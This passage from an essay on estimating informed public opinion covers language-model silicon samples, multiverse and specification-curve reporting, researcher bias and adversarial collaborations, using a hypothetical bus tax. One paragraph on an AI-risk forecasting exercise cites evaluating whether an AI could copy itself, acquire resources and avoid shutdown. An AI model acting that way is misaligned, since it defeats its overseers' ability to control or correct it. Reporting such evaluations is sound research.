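| Raise the minimum wage | 36–68 | 28 | 98 | 95 | 99 |
| Allow race and gender as factors in hiring and admissions | 56–70 | 60 | 26 | 89 | 95 |
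| Increase immigration | 46–66 | 77 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Raise tariffs on most imports | 57–64 | 99 | 91 | 56 | 3 |

The four models' predictions of votes on tariffs were within 7 points of each other. When the models judged the same people's long-term interests instead, support for tariffs was 99% with one model and 3% with another. A designer could therefore make an "enlightened" public back or oppose tariffs just by choosing the model.

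Fulay and colleagues see a benefit in the trustee approach where experts mostly agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%, which brought it into line with scientific opinion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models' default answer already matched the experts' on every topic with an expert consensus. The experiment therefore can't show whether the trustee reasoned well about people's interests or just repeated the default. Expert agreement is also itself an idealization, as it was in Buturovic and Klein's test.

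*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a different ideal, the deliberative poll, to judge whether chatbots influence people's political views for better or worse. Its participants were 4,088 real Americans, not a silicon sample. Each talked for about ten minutes with one of six models, either about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls.

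The conversations about policy tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the polls had, and those about travel did not. But deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while talking to a chatbot left it about the same. The six models had very similar effects, so a comparison with human deliberation could reveal a slant they all shared, but comparing them with one another would not.

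Hewitt and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a fair way of discussing it. This is a stronger argument than any for a particular value of w, since it doesn't require anyone to accept an answer in advance. But the designer still has to make choices. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts select the briefing material for the polls and cannot do so from a "view from nowhere". They also accept that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll did, and that their benchmark would then wrongly count the difference against the chatbot.

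### Cheap reruns, honest and otherwise

A computer can do in a few hours work that would take human survey teams years, and AI agents can now choose and run the specifications. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes how agents with competing research perspectives analysed the same international survey data on immigration and support for welfare. They tried 4,392 specifications, and the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones. An honest designer could use a set of results like this to see how fragile a conclusion is before anyone relies on it.

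The same map would help a dishonest designer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 configurations, the models' responses ranged from the opposite of anchoring to an effect stronger than researchers usually find in people. Depending on which defensible selection of models and prompts they used, a researcher could report that language models are anchored just as humans are or that they aren't anchored at all.

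A designer who tries several prompts can easily find one that gives a favourable result. Suppose that reasonable prompts for the bus tax give estimates centred on 46% support, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A prompt picked at random has about a 16% chance of showing a majority for the tax. The chance of finding at least one such prompt is 82% after trying ten unrelated prompts and 97% after trying twenty. If the designer publishes all ten results, readers will usually see one or two majorities for the tax and eight or nine against it, but if the designer publishes only a favourable one, readers will see nothing wrong with it.

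Cummins found the same effect by accident. The test that split the 85 real people into halves compared how well one half and a silicon sample predicted the other half's correlation. A given silicon sample did better than the human half a little less than half the time, but at least one of the many configurations did better in 99.7% of the splits. Someone who wanted to show that a language model is better than a survey could therefore nearly always have found a configuration that appeared to do so.

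Cummins recommends deciding beforehand which human data the silicon sample must match, choosing a configuration on one part of the data, and then testing it on the rest to detect matches that were due to luck. In the 85-person data, the best configuration was off by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.38 in the second. The method worked much better with 500 voters, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

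This safeguard is hard to apply to informed opinion. The designer can test a silicon sample against what people currently think, but a match there is weak evidence of a match after a briefing. Claude-Haiku-5.5 was the only model in the Korean study that started within the margin of error of the real panel, and it ended 22 points away. The proper test would use a deliberative poll on the same issue, but a designer who has that poll no longer needs the simulation. Polls on other issues are some help, but results from Crainic and colleagues suggest that a prompt that works on one topic may fail on another.

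Checks that need no large survey can at least rule out bad simulations. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two: whether the simulated answers are logically consistent, and whether they fit what experts on the subject expect. None of the nine models tested on a task related to fact-checking passed both. Passing would not have proved the answers right, especially since a simulation that confirms what the experts expected may only be repeating their assumptions.

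Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments, without treating the final vote as an estimate of anything. Over three rounds of their policy debates, the average number of distinct reasons each participant gave rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and about three quarters of the participants gave reasons for both sides. In the town, a simulated debate might turn up a fact about bus timetables or property tax that neither camp had thought to put in its test. The two camps would still have to check the fact and decide whether to include it, and they couldn't assume that the debate had covered everything real residents care about. Jang and colleagues had no human data on arguments to compare with theirs.

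## Reporting how the conclusion changes

A designer who has run many specifications still has to decide how much to publish. In a full sensitivity report, a reader can find:

- the estimate under each specification, with its margin of error;
- the verdict under each specification, and whether it differs from the verdict of the ordinary survey;
- the choice that causes most of the variation;
- the camp that endorses each specification;
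- the choices that the designer never varied.

Estimates and conclusions need separate columns because one can change without the other. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 34% of the reanalyses came close to the original estimate, but 74% reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

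### A sample report

The invented report below concerns the bus tax, which 46% of the town's residents support in an ordinary survey. The designer combined three definitions of "informed" with two forms of the regression, one in which knowledge has the same effect on tenants and homeowners and one in which the effect may differ.

| | Definition of "informed" | Effect of knowledge | Informed support | Majority for the tax? | Who accepts the specification |
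|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Civics test | Same | 56% | Yes | Supporters |
| B | Civics test | May differ | 58% | Yes | Supporters |
| C | Bus-plan test | Same | 46% | No | Opponents |
| D | Bus-plan test | May differ | 45% | No | Opponents |
| E | Agreement with economists | Same | 52% | Yes | Both |
| F | Agreement with economists | May differ | 49% | No | Both |

- Margin of error: about 5 points on each estimate.
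- Verdict flips: the tax fails in the ordinary survey, and A, B and E reverse that.
- Decisive choice: the definition of "informed" causes 95% of the variation. Under the economists' definition, the form of the model decides the verdict.
- Never varied: all six specifications use the same survey and the question "Do you want the tax?", and score "don't know" as wrong. They hold only home ownership constant, although car ownership probably matters too. Nobody ran a deliberative poll.

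The last column is useful only if the camps fill it in before they see the estimates. Otherwise each camp can accept whatever favours its side. The two specifications that both camps accept give 52% and 49%, which are on opposite sides of 50% and well within the margin of error. They therefore don't settle the vote, and the council has to decide which kind of knowledge should count.

Okubo recommends reporting how much of the disagreement is about the world and how much is about the model. An informed-opinion report needs a third category for disagreement about what residents ought to know, which accounts for most of the disagreement in this one.

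Designers can easily leave out the list of choices they never varied. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, a tutorial on collecting specifications from many researchers, warns that an analyst can still add or omit specifications selectively. Readers can see a suspicious addition in the table, but they can't see an omission unless the designer lists it.

### Reading a specification curve

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson set out specification curve analysis in a 2020 article in Nature Human Behaviour. Their chart has two panels. The upper panel shows each estimate as a dot, ordered from smallest to largest, so the dots form a rising curve. The lower panel has a row for every option, with a mark beneath each dot whose specification uses that option. The sample report would look like this, with numbers in place of dots in the top row:

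| | D | C | F | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed support** | 45% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 56% | 58% |
| Civics test | | | | | ● | ● |
| Bus-plan test | ● | ● | | | | |
| Agreement with economists | | | ● | ● | | |
| Effect of knowledge the same | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Effect of knowledge may differ | ● | | ● | | | ● |

A reader should first find where the curve crosses 50%, the value that decides the verdict. Here it crosses between F and E. Next, the reader should look for rows whose marks bunch at one end. The civics marks are all on the right and the bus-plan marks are all on the left, so the definition strongly affects the estimate. The marks for the two model forms are scattered, so that choice matters little on average. Finally, the reader should compare specifications on either side of the 50% line. E and F differ only in model form, so that choice alone explains why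 their verdicts differ.

Large sets of specifications are much harder to read. When Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to the claim that hurricanes with female names are deadlier, they ran 1,728 specifications but plotted only the 50 most extreme estimates and 200 random ones. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, show that even with 144 specifications it is very hard to match a dot to its marks, and every extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of dots.

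They propose drawing a tree instead. A program splits the specifications by whichever choice best separates high estimates from low ones, splits each group the same way, and then removes the branches that explain little. In a 144-specification version of the hurricane analysis, the tree shows that only one combination of four choices consistently produced negative estimates. The analyst decides how much to prune. Linde, Sun and Chan kept enough branches to explain 90% of the variation, but they call this a value judgement and recommend registering the threshold in advance.

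Specification curve analysis also tests the curve as a whole, by checking whether a summary such as the median estimate is further from zero than would be expected by chance if every specification had a true effect of zero. For the bus tax, a significant result would mean that knowledge affects opinion, but it would not show the council which side an informed public would take.

### Which choice matters most

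A variance share is the percentage of the variation among estimates that is associated with one choice. Calculating it for the sample report takes four steps.

1. Average the six estimates, which gives 51%.
2. Subtract 51 from each estimate, square the results and add them: 25 + 49 + 25 + 36 + 1 + 4 = 140. This is the total variation.
3. Average the estimates for each definition, which gives 57% for civics, 45.5% for the bus plan and 50.5% for the economists. Subtract 51 from each average, square the results, double them because each definition has two specifications, and add them: 72 + 60.5 + 0.5 = 133.
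4. Divide 133 by 140. The definition's share is 95%.

By the same calculation, the form of the model accounts for about 0.5%. The remaining 4.5% comes from the interaction between the two choices. Letting the effect of knowledge differ raises the civics estimate by two points but lowers the economists' estimate by three, so the two changes mostly cancel in the average.

A small share can therefore hide a change of verdict, as it does between E and F. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reran ten published papers under many specifications and used a measure closer to the verdict. For each choice, it compares the percentage of specifications that support the published conclusion under one option with the percentage under another. In the eight papers with any supporting specifications, the most decisive choice changed this percentage by 15 to 93 points. In the sample report, all the civics specifications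 show a majority for the tax and none of the bus-plan specifications do, a difference of 100 points. The form of the model makes a difference of 33 points, which is far more noticeable than a share of 0.5%.

Shares of the variation also depend on which estimates are in the set. If the designer published only A and B, the form of the model would account for all the variation, although the two estimates differ by only two points. A report should therefore give each effect's size in percentage points beside its share. Even the largest share may be modest, like the 16% that Crainic and colleagues found for question framing on gun control.

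### Why 80% agreement is not an 80% chance

Three of the six specifications in the sample report show an informed majority for the tax, and three show a majority against it. If a supporter adds nine near-copies of the civics test, each estimating informed support at about 56%, the share showing a majority for the tax rises from 50% to 80% (12 of 15). If an opponent instead adds nine near-copies of the bus-plan test, the share falls to 20%.

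The council could turn such a count into a probability only by assuming that every specification is equally likely to be right. Ignoring sampling error, a councillor who thinks there is a 70% chance that the bus-plan test is the right standard should put the chance of an informed majority for the tax at 30% at most, however many civics tests the count includes. Other councillors might say that probability doesn't apply here, because what people ought to know is not a fact anyone could discover.

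Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term from a 2022 survey of multiverse charts. The survey recommends treating every result that occurs, even once, as possible, and ignoring how often it occurs. On that reading, 12 out of 15 and 3 out of 6 both mean that the verdict can go either way. This protects readers against padding, but the choice of which specifications to include matters more, because one bad specification can widen the range as much as a good one.

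Agreement can also mean little when specifications have a lot in common. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers in several disciplines, that different ways of processing data may produce nearly identical datasets, and so consistent results. They recommend measuring and reporting this similarity. The 74% agreement among the reanalyses in Nature needs similar caution, because all the reanalysts used the original data.

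### Extreme bounds, the older version

Economists argued about this kind of reporting in the 1980s. In 1983, Edward Leamer complained that researchers ran many regressions and published the ones they liked. He proposed extreme bounds analysis, in which the analyst decides which variables must stay in the model, labels the rest doubtful, and calculates the smallest and largest estimates that different treatments of the doubtful variables can produce. The conclusion is sturdy if both bounds have the same sign and fragile otherwise.

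Leamer tried the method on US data about whether executions deter murder. He labelled the variables the way five imaginary people with different beliefs might, including a "right winger" and a "bleeding heart". Both bounds implied deterrence only when he used the right winger's labels.

Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker objected in 1985 that the bounds depend on which variables the analyst labels doubtful. The bus tax shows why this is a serious problem. In the simplest civics model, informed support is 56% with home ownership held constant and 50% without it. Without misapplying the method, a supporter of the tax can call home ownership essential and report 56%, while an opponent can call it doubtful, report a range of 50% to 56%, and describe the majority as fragile.

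Leamer argued the same year that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of estimates is narrow enough to be useful. This standard is sensible, but someone still has to judge what is credible. His example of five imaginary people suggests a better approach, which is to publish a separate range for each set of labels and name the kind of person who would choose it. The analyst still labels the variables, but readers can see how the labels were used.

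### Reflection, persuasion and inference

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse. They have the most trust in the first, reflection, which is the critical use Steegen and colleagues made of it.

The second use is persuasion. Julia Rohrer used a specification curve this way in a 2017 study of birth order and personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference between older and younger siblings. The results were uniform enough that readers could disagree about many of the analytic choices and still accept the conclusion. Researchers might, however, leave out a multiverse that failed to support their argument, just as they might leave out an inconvenient robustness check.

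A multiverse persuades readers by showing that the conclusion holds whichever choice is right, but only if they think the right choice is in the set. An opponent of the bus tax who thinks residents need to know the plan's cost has no reason to change their mind after seeing a thousand specifications based on the civics test. Twenge and colleagues similarly disputed the set of specifications in Orben and Przybylski's analysis of teenagers and technology.

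Jessica Hullman (2026), in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason why researchers should find it easier to agree on a set of analyses than on a single one, and compares the idea to expecting a group to agree on a twelve-course tasting menu more easily than on a pizza. That seems too pessimistic for rival definitions of "informed", because each camp can accept a list that contains the other's definition without endorsing it, whereas a single analysis forces one camp to give way. However, agreeing on the list doesn't commit either camp to a verdict.

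The third use of a multiverse is inference, which means drawing a conclusion about the world from all the specifications together. This requires every specification to measure the same quantity, and rival definitions of "informed" do not. Modelled democracy depends on inference, which is the hardest of the uses to justify.

Rohrer and colleagues also warn that reporting hundreds of analyses can create false certainty, because nobody can criticise each of them. Now that AI agents can run analyses so easily, a large number of them is no longer a sign of careful work.

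### Reporting standards and their uptake

Short and colleagues also want researchers to list what they excluded and why. They would include a specification if its author could defend it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in the paper. They apply this test to whole combinations of options, because two reasonable options can be unreasonable together. For example, a strict rule for removing extreme values may leave too few people for a complex model.

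They want researchers to register the planned summary along with the list, and to explain the results in words instead of leaving readers to interpret a chart. Some of the same researchers developed the Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool, software for recording these decisions.

Crainic and colleagues propose a reporting standard for prompts, because researchers who use silicon samples often don't disclose the persona, framing or temperature. *TOP 2025*, an update to guidelines on openness in research, now lists multiverse studies as a way to verify a finding. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues urge researchers to run a multiverse on their own studies rather than wait for critics to do it. This guidance comes from fields where the disputes are mostly about method, so a designer estimating informed opinion should add the column showing which camp accepts what.

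Practice is well behind the proposals. Nepomuceno, Ghosal, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis reviewed 613 multiverse-style studies in 2026 and found that only 72.4% contained at least one chart of the results. Many of the charts are density plots, which show how often each estimate occurs but not which choices produced it, so readers cannot tell from them what would change the conclusion.

Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, thinks multiverse analysis makes it easy for researchers to avoid committing to any conclusion. A review of multiverse analyses from 2025 gave Modrák tentative evidence that some researchers do this. Modrák proposes judging a multiverse by its worst specification and treating a large number of specifications as a weakness.

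The first rule would strongly encourage designers to remove poor regressions, and it suits technical choices, where experts can often agree on what is poor. It works badly for rival definitions, because supporters of the bus tax would call the bus-plan test the worst specification, opponents would say the same of the civics test, and each side could dismiss the whole report. The second rule fits the sample report well, because six specifications were enough to show everything that mattered.

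### How a complete report can mislead

A designer can publish every estimate and still mislead readers, most simply by putting an average in the headline. The mean of the sample report is 51%, so the designer could announce that "an informed majority narrowly backs the tax", although no specification gives 51%. The median is no safer. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) notes that specification curve analysis reports the median by default, which here is 50.5%. Adding one more version of the bus-plan test, at 46%, would lower the median to 49% and reverse the headline.

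Another way is to give a range without explaining it. "Informed support is between 45% and 58%" is true, but it sounds like a margin of error, with the real figure probably somewhere in the middle. Almost all the width comes from the choice of definition, since the civics estimates are two points apart, the bus-plan estimates one and the economists' estimates three. An unexplained range also helps anyone who wants informed opinion to look unclear. Modrák mentions anecdotal evidence that people have used multiverse analyses to manufacture doubt about Covid-19 precautions.

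The designer can also put the conflicting results in an appendix, for example by presenting A, B and E as the main results and listing C, D and F as "robustness checks". Every number would be available, but most councillors would read only the summary and conclude that informed residents want the tax. An honest summary would say in one sentence that support is 56% to 58% if being informed means knowing civics, and 45% to 46% if it means knowing the bus plan.

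## Having opposed camps design the test and the briefing

A full report shows every choice behind an estimate, but people from one side may still have made them all. Adversarial design brings in their opponents before anyone writes a question. This is slow and often irritating, so a council might reasonably ask how much a designer's politics affect the result.

### Researchers' politics and their results

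The most direct evidence comes from research on immigration. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams with 161 researchers in all used the same survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and health care. The teams submitted their plans before running their models. Everyone who finished became an author of the article whatever they found, so nobody had a professional reason to want a particular answer.

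The teams still disagreed widely. Of their 1,253 estimates, slightly more than half were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences using 107 recorded decisions and the researchers' expertise and attitudes to immigration. Together, these factors left 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained, and the researchers' characteristics accounted for at most 1.2%.

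That seemed to rule out politics as an important influence, but Nate Breznau reanalysed the data with George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and reached a different conclusion. Before seeing any data, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, classed 31 of the 71 teams with usable results as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive. For pro-immigration teams, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 0.085 on a standardised scale, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd.

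The two groups had differed on whether to merge the questions on different policies into one score, whether to count immigrants already in a country or those arriving, whether to use a multilevel model, which countries to include, and whether to use the 2016 survey. Combinations of these choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis missed the effect because it held such choices constant. If politics affects results through the choice of model, holding the model constant removes that effect.

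Katrin Auspurg, who had criticised the 3.6 billion regressions, also disputes this finding. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but found that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Including those estimates made the effect of politics statistically insignificant. According to a blog summary, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the charge of a coding error is "simply false" and that they see no reason to correct their conclusions.

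Borjas and Breznau had also run 883 models, and the effect was significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Two pairs of researchers thus ran many specifications on the same data, and one concluded that the effect was robust and the other that it was absent. The raw gap between the groups was only 0.033 and became large only after the adjustment for discipline. Because one side had nine teams, how four teams are treated can easily decide the result. It is therefore uncertain whether politics shaped the estimates in this experiment.

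However, nobody disputes that the teams reached opposite answers, so a designer who wants a particular answer has plenty of room to find it. Designers also have a much stronger motive to look for one when a council is voting on a tax than in an experiment where nothing was at stake. Together, these are reason enough to involve both sides, even without proof that designers usually cheat or deceive themselves.

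### A joint design in seven steps

An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents plan together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed a protocol for such studies, which Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) revised after trying it, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Estimating informed opinion takes some further steps, because the camps must also agree on what people ought to know. Supporters and opponents of the town's bus tax could proceed as follows.

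1. **Choose the camps.** The organiser can invite individuals, which is quick and makes it possible to choose people who will cooperate. Or campaign groups can nominate their own representatives, who may be harder to work with, but whose side will find it harder to disown the result. A compromise is for each group to nominate several people and for the organiser to choose among them for their expertise. The organiser should also publish the list of camps early, so that anyone left out can object.

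2. **Agree the question.** Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration teams had tested several hypotheses, since they could choose among six policy areas and different measures of immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, not to find the best test. That is a fair defence of their study, but camps trying to settle a dispute do need one question. "Do you want better buses?" and "Do you want to pay more local tax?" would each suit one side. If the camps cannot agree on a wording, they can put each version to a random half of the sample and see whether it matters.

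3. **State what would count against each side.** The protocol asks both sides to look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and to say in advance how they would interpret unwelcome ones. A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret later than a general prediction, but it may produce no winner. Suppose the camps agree that informed support above 55% counts against the opponents and below 45% counts against the supporters. If true informed support is 52% and the margin of error is 5 points, the study will end undecided about 88% of the time. Surveying four times as many people would halve the margin and allow thresholds of 52.5% and 47.5%, but the study would still end undecided about two times in three. The camps should do this calculation before they spend the money.

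4. **Write the items jointly.** Each camp can write its own questions and its own part of the briefing, which the other camp then checks for errors. This gives both sides their strongest case, though readers may get two sets of facts that never meet. Joint drafting forces the camps to confront each other's evidence but takes longest. A neutral writer can also draft everything for both camps to review, which produces the clearest text but gives the writer the first say on what matters. For a knowledge test, each side could propose ten facts with sources and strike out at most three of the other side's, leaving at least fourteen.

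5. **Appoint an arbiter.** One trusted person is cheap and can settle small disputes quickly. A neutral team suits a large study and depends less on one person's judgement. Kahneman's protocol gives the arbiter a lot of power, including control of the data and the casting vote on where to publish. The camps therefore need to agree on the arbiter before they write down their predictions.

6. **Fix the analysis beforehand.** A complete plan, with the computer code already written, leaves the least room for later argument. But real data often cause problems that nobody expected. An alternative is to develop the analysis on part of the data and apply it unchanged to the rest. This uses up some of the sample, but allows the team to correct mistakes before they can affect the verdict.

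7. **Publish dissents.** A single agreed text is easier for a council to use, while separate statements prevent either side from blocking publication by refusing to sign. The protocol asks for a shared account of the results and allows individual discussions whose length the participants have agreed in advance. If one side walks out, the arbiter may publish with the other and should report what happened.

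The protocol also asks participants to accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more study. Deadlines matter too, because delays tend to cause quarrels.

### What happened when opponents worked together

Kahneman's own collaboration concerned a puzzle in which participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make this mistake because they judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

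Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist in Berlin, thought that ambiguous wording was a simpler explanation for some of the evidence. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" can on a guest list. Hertwig proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the mistake would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the mistake would persist. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data by asking separate groups of students to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions.

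| Description | With one unrelated category | With no other category | With five other categories, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, original "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated category, and the mistake disappeared for the clearer wording. For the third experiment, Kahneman proposed adding five other categories and asking people to rank them all, and the mistake came back. Mellers and colleagues report that none of them had expected this pattern.

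Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that the other categories encouraged people to make comparisons, and each admitted that his account was incomplete. But Kahneman wrote that two of the experiments had conclusively rejected the idea that people misread "and". Hertwig agreed that the ambiguity mattered less in those experiments but thought it too early to say that it played no role. For a survey designer, the most useful finding is that an apparently harmless neighbouring question changed the answers, an effect both experts had overlooked while arguing about the word "and".

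An *Erratum* (2001) explains that Edwin Locke had already used a similar method with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when regions including the front of the brain broadcast information about it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a network affects itself, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports the results.

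Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, the pass and fail criteria and how to interpret possible outcomes. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed all the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded brain activity in three ways. For two of these, they developed the analysis on a third of the participants and tested it on the rest.

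Each theory made a prediction that failed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there recorded this pattern, although electrodes elsewhere detected responses to pictures vanishing. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture, and they did not. It did correctly predict that activity at the back would last as long as the picture.

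In the article, the neutral researchers describe the challenges to each theory, and the two camps each give their own interpretation. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of integrated information theory objected that the electrode analysis had not strictly followed the registered rule for choosing sites. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data.

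People in neither camp started a bigger quarrel. The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the article for Nature and complained that it had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test the predictions. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and denied that the experiment tested the theory's fundamental claims. Joel Snyder, another critic, said other theories could have produced the same predictions.

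This criticism has some force. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested proposals about where in the brain consciousness arises, and that a theorist could abandon those and keep the mathematical core. But the theories' own supporters had endorsed the test, which makes a failed prediction harder to dismiss than one chosen by an opponent. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory.

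*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from artificial intelligence. The "concerned" group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

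Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer on the probability of AI causing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, which included extinction, major population decline and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The collaboration would have missed this common ground if it had asked only about 2100. The later journal article is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

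### Agreeing on the test but not on the conclusion

These collaborations produced agreement on a test, or at least on which questions mattered, but not on the answer. A person can have many reasons for holding a view, and a single study usually bears on only one or two of them. Mellers and colleagues say that theoretical agreement is unnecessary, and measure success by surprising results and new hypotheses. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that other people may change their minds.

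Scientists can leave a question open for years, but a council has to vote on the bus tax. It should therefore ask each camp to sign three statements separately:

- The test and the briefing are fair.
- The result correctly reports what residents who have learned these facts would favour.
- The council should act on the result.

An opponent of the tax could sign the statement about fairness and still believe that the council should respect the ordinary survey, in which only 46% support the tax. Combining the two statements in one document would force this person either to reject a fair test or to accept a theory of democracy they disagree with. If both camps sign only the fairness statement, the result is still useful to the council, because neither camp can later call the test biased without explaining why it approved it.

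The same distinction protects the organiser from misleading readers. "Experts from both sides designed this study" can be true even if one side rejects the outcome, but readers may think both sides accept it. The headline should list which statements each camp signed.

### Briefings that both sides have checked

Opinion researchers have long used a simpler form of joint design, in which people with opposing interests check the briefing material. Organisers of deliberative polls usually set up an advisory committee of stakeholders to do this. The members only have to say whether the material is accurate and whether it leaves out an important argument. They don't have to run the study, predict its outcome or agree on an analysis.

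The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does something similar in surveys on American policy. Respondents read a short briefing on a proposal, rate arguments for and against it, and then give their own view. Proponents and opponents review the drafts, so each side can correct its own case and point out errors in the other's. The respondents' ratings also provide a rough check on balance. If 70% find the arguments for a proposal convincing and 68% find those against it convincing, neither case was obviously weak. A gap such as 70% to 30% is harder to interpret, because one side may have a weak case or the researchers may have written it badly.

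The advisory board of the 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which included supporters of both sides, checked the briefing papers, and the assembly's members heard speakers with opposing views. A team led by the Constitution Unit at University College London recruited 50 members of the public to spend two weekends considering trade and migration after Britain left the European Union. The organisers matched members to the population on several characteristics, including how they had voted in the referendum. Of the 50, 25 had voted Leave, 22 had voted Remain and three had not voted. Leave had 53% of those who voted, close to its national share of 52%.

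The organisers also decided to ask members what kind of Brexit they wanted, not whether Brexit should happen. This made it much easier for Leave supporters to take part, since the assembly could not overturn their victory. The members preferred a bespoke trade deal and continued free movement of labour with stricter use of the controls already available. If the government couldn't get a deal, most preferred staying in the single market and customs union to leaving without one. A committed Leave campaigner could accept the briefing and still think these conclusions missed the point of the referendum.

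South Korea's poll on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors, which Jang and colleagues later tried to simulate, gave opposing camps a larger role under much more pressure. President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap the reactors, but construction was already under way, so in 2017 the government suspended work and left the recommendation to a public process. Kim Ji-hyung, a former Supreme Court judge, chaired a nine-member committee of people without a declared position on nuclear power. Organisations on both sides had been able to review the list of possible members and object to names.

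The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and selected 500 of those willing to take part, balancing the group by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 471 completed the process, which lasted about a month. They attended an opening session, studied a booklet and online lectures, and met for three days in October. Representatives of the two camps wrote their own arguments for the booklet and supplied the speakers.

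This arrangement gave each side control of its own case, but it also led to arguments about the contents of the booklet, which reached the panel later than planned. Campaigners against the reactors threatened to withdraw over what they saw as unfair rules. Supporters of the reactors later protested when the government discouraged staff of public nuclear bodies from campaigning. But both camps stayed to the end, and the government accepted the panel's recommendation to resume construction.

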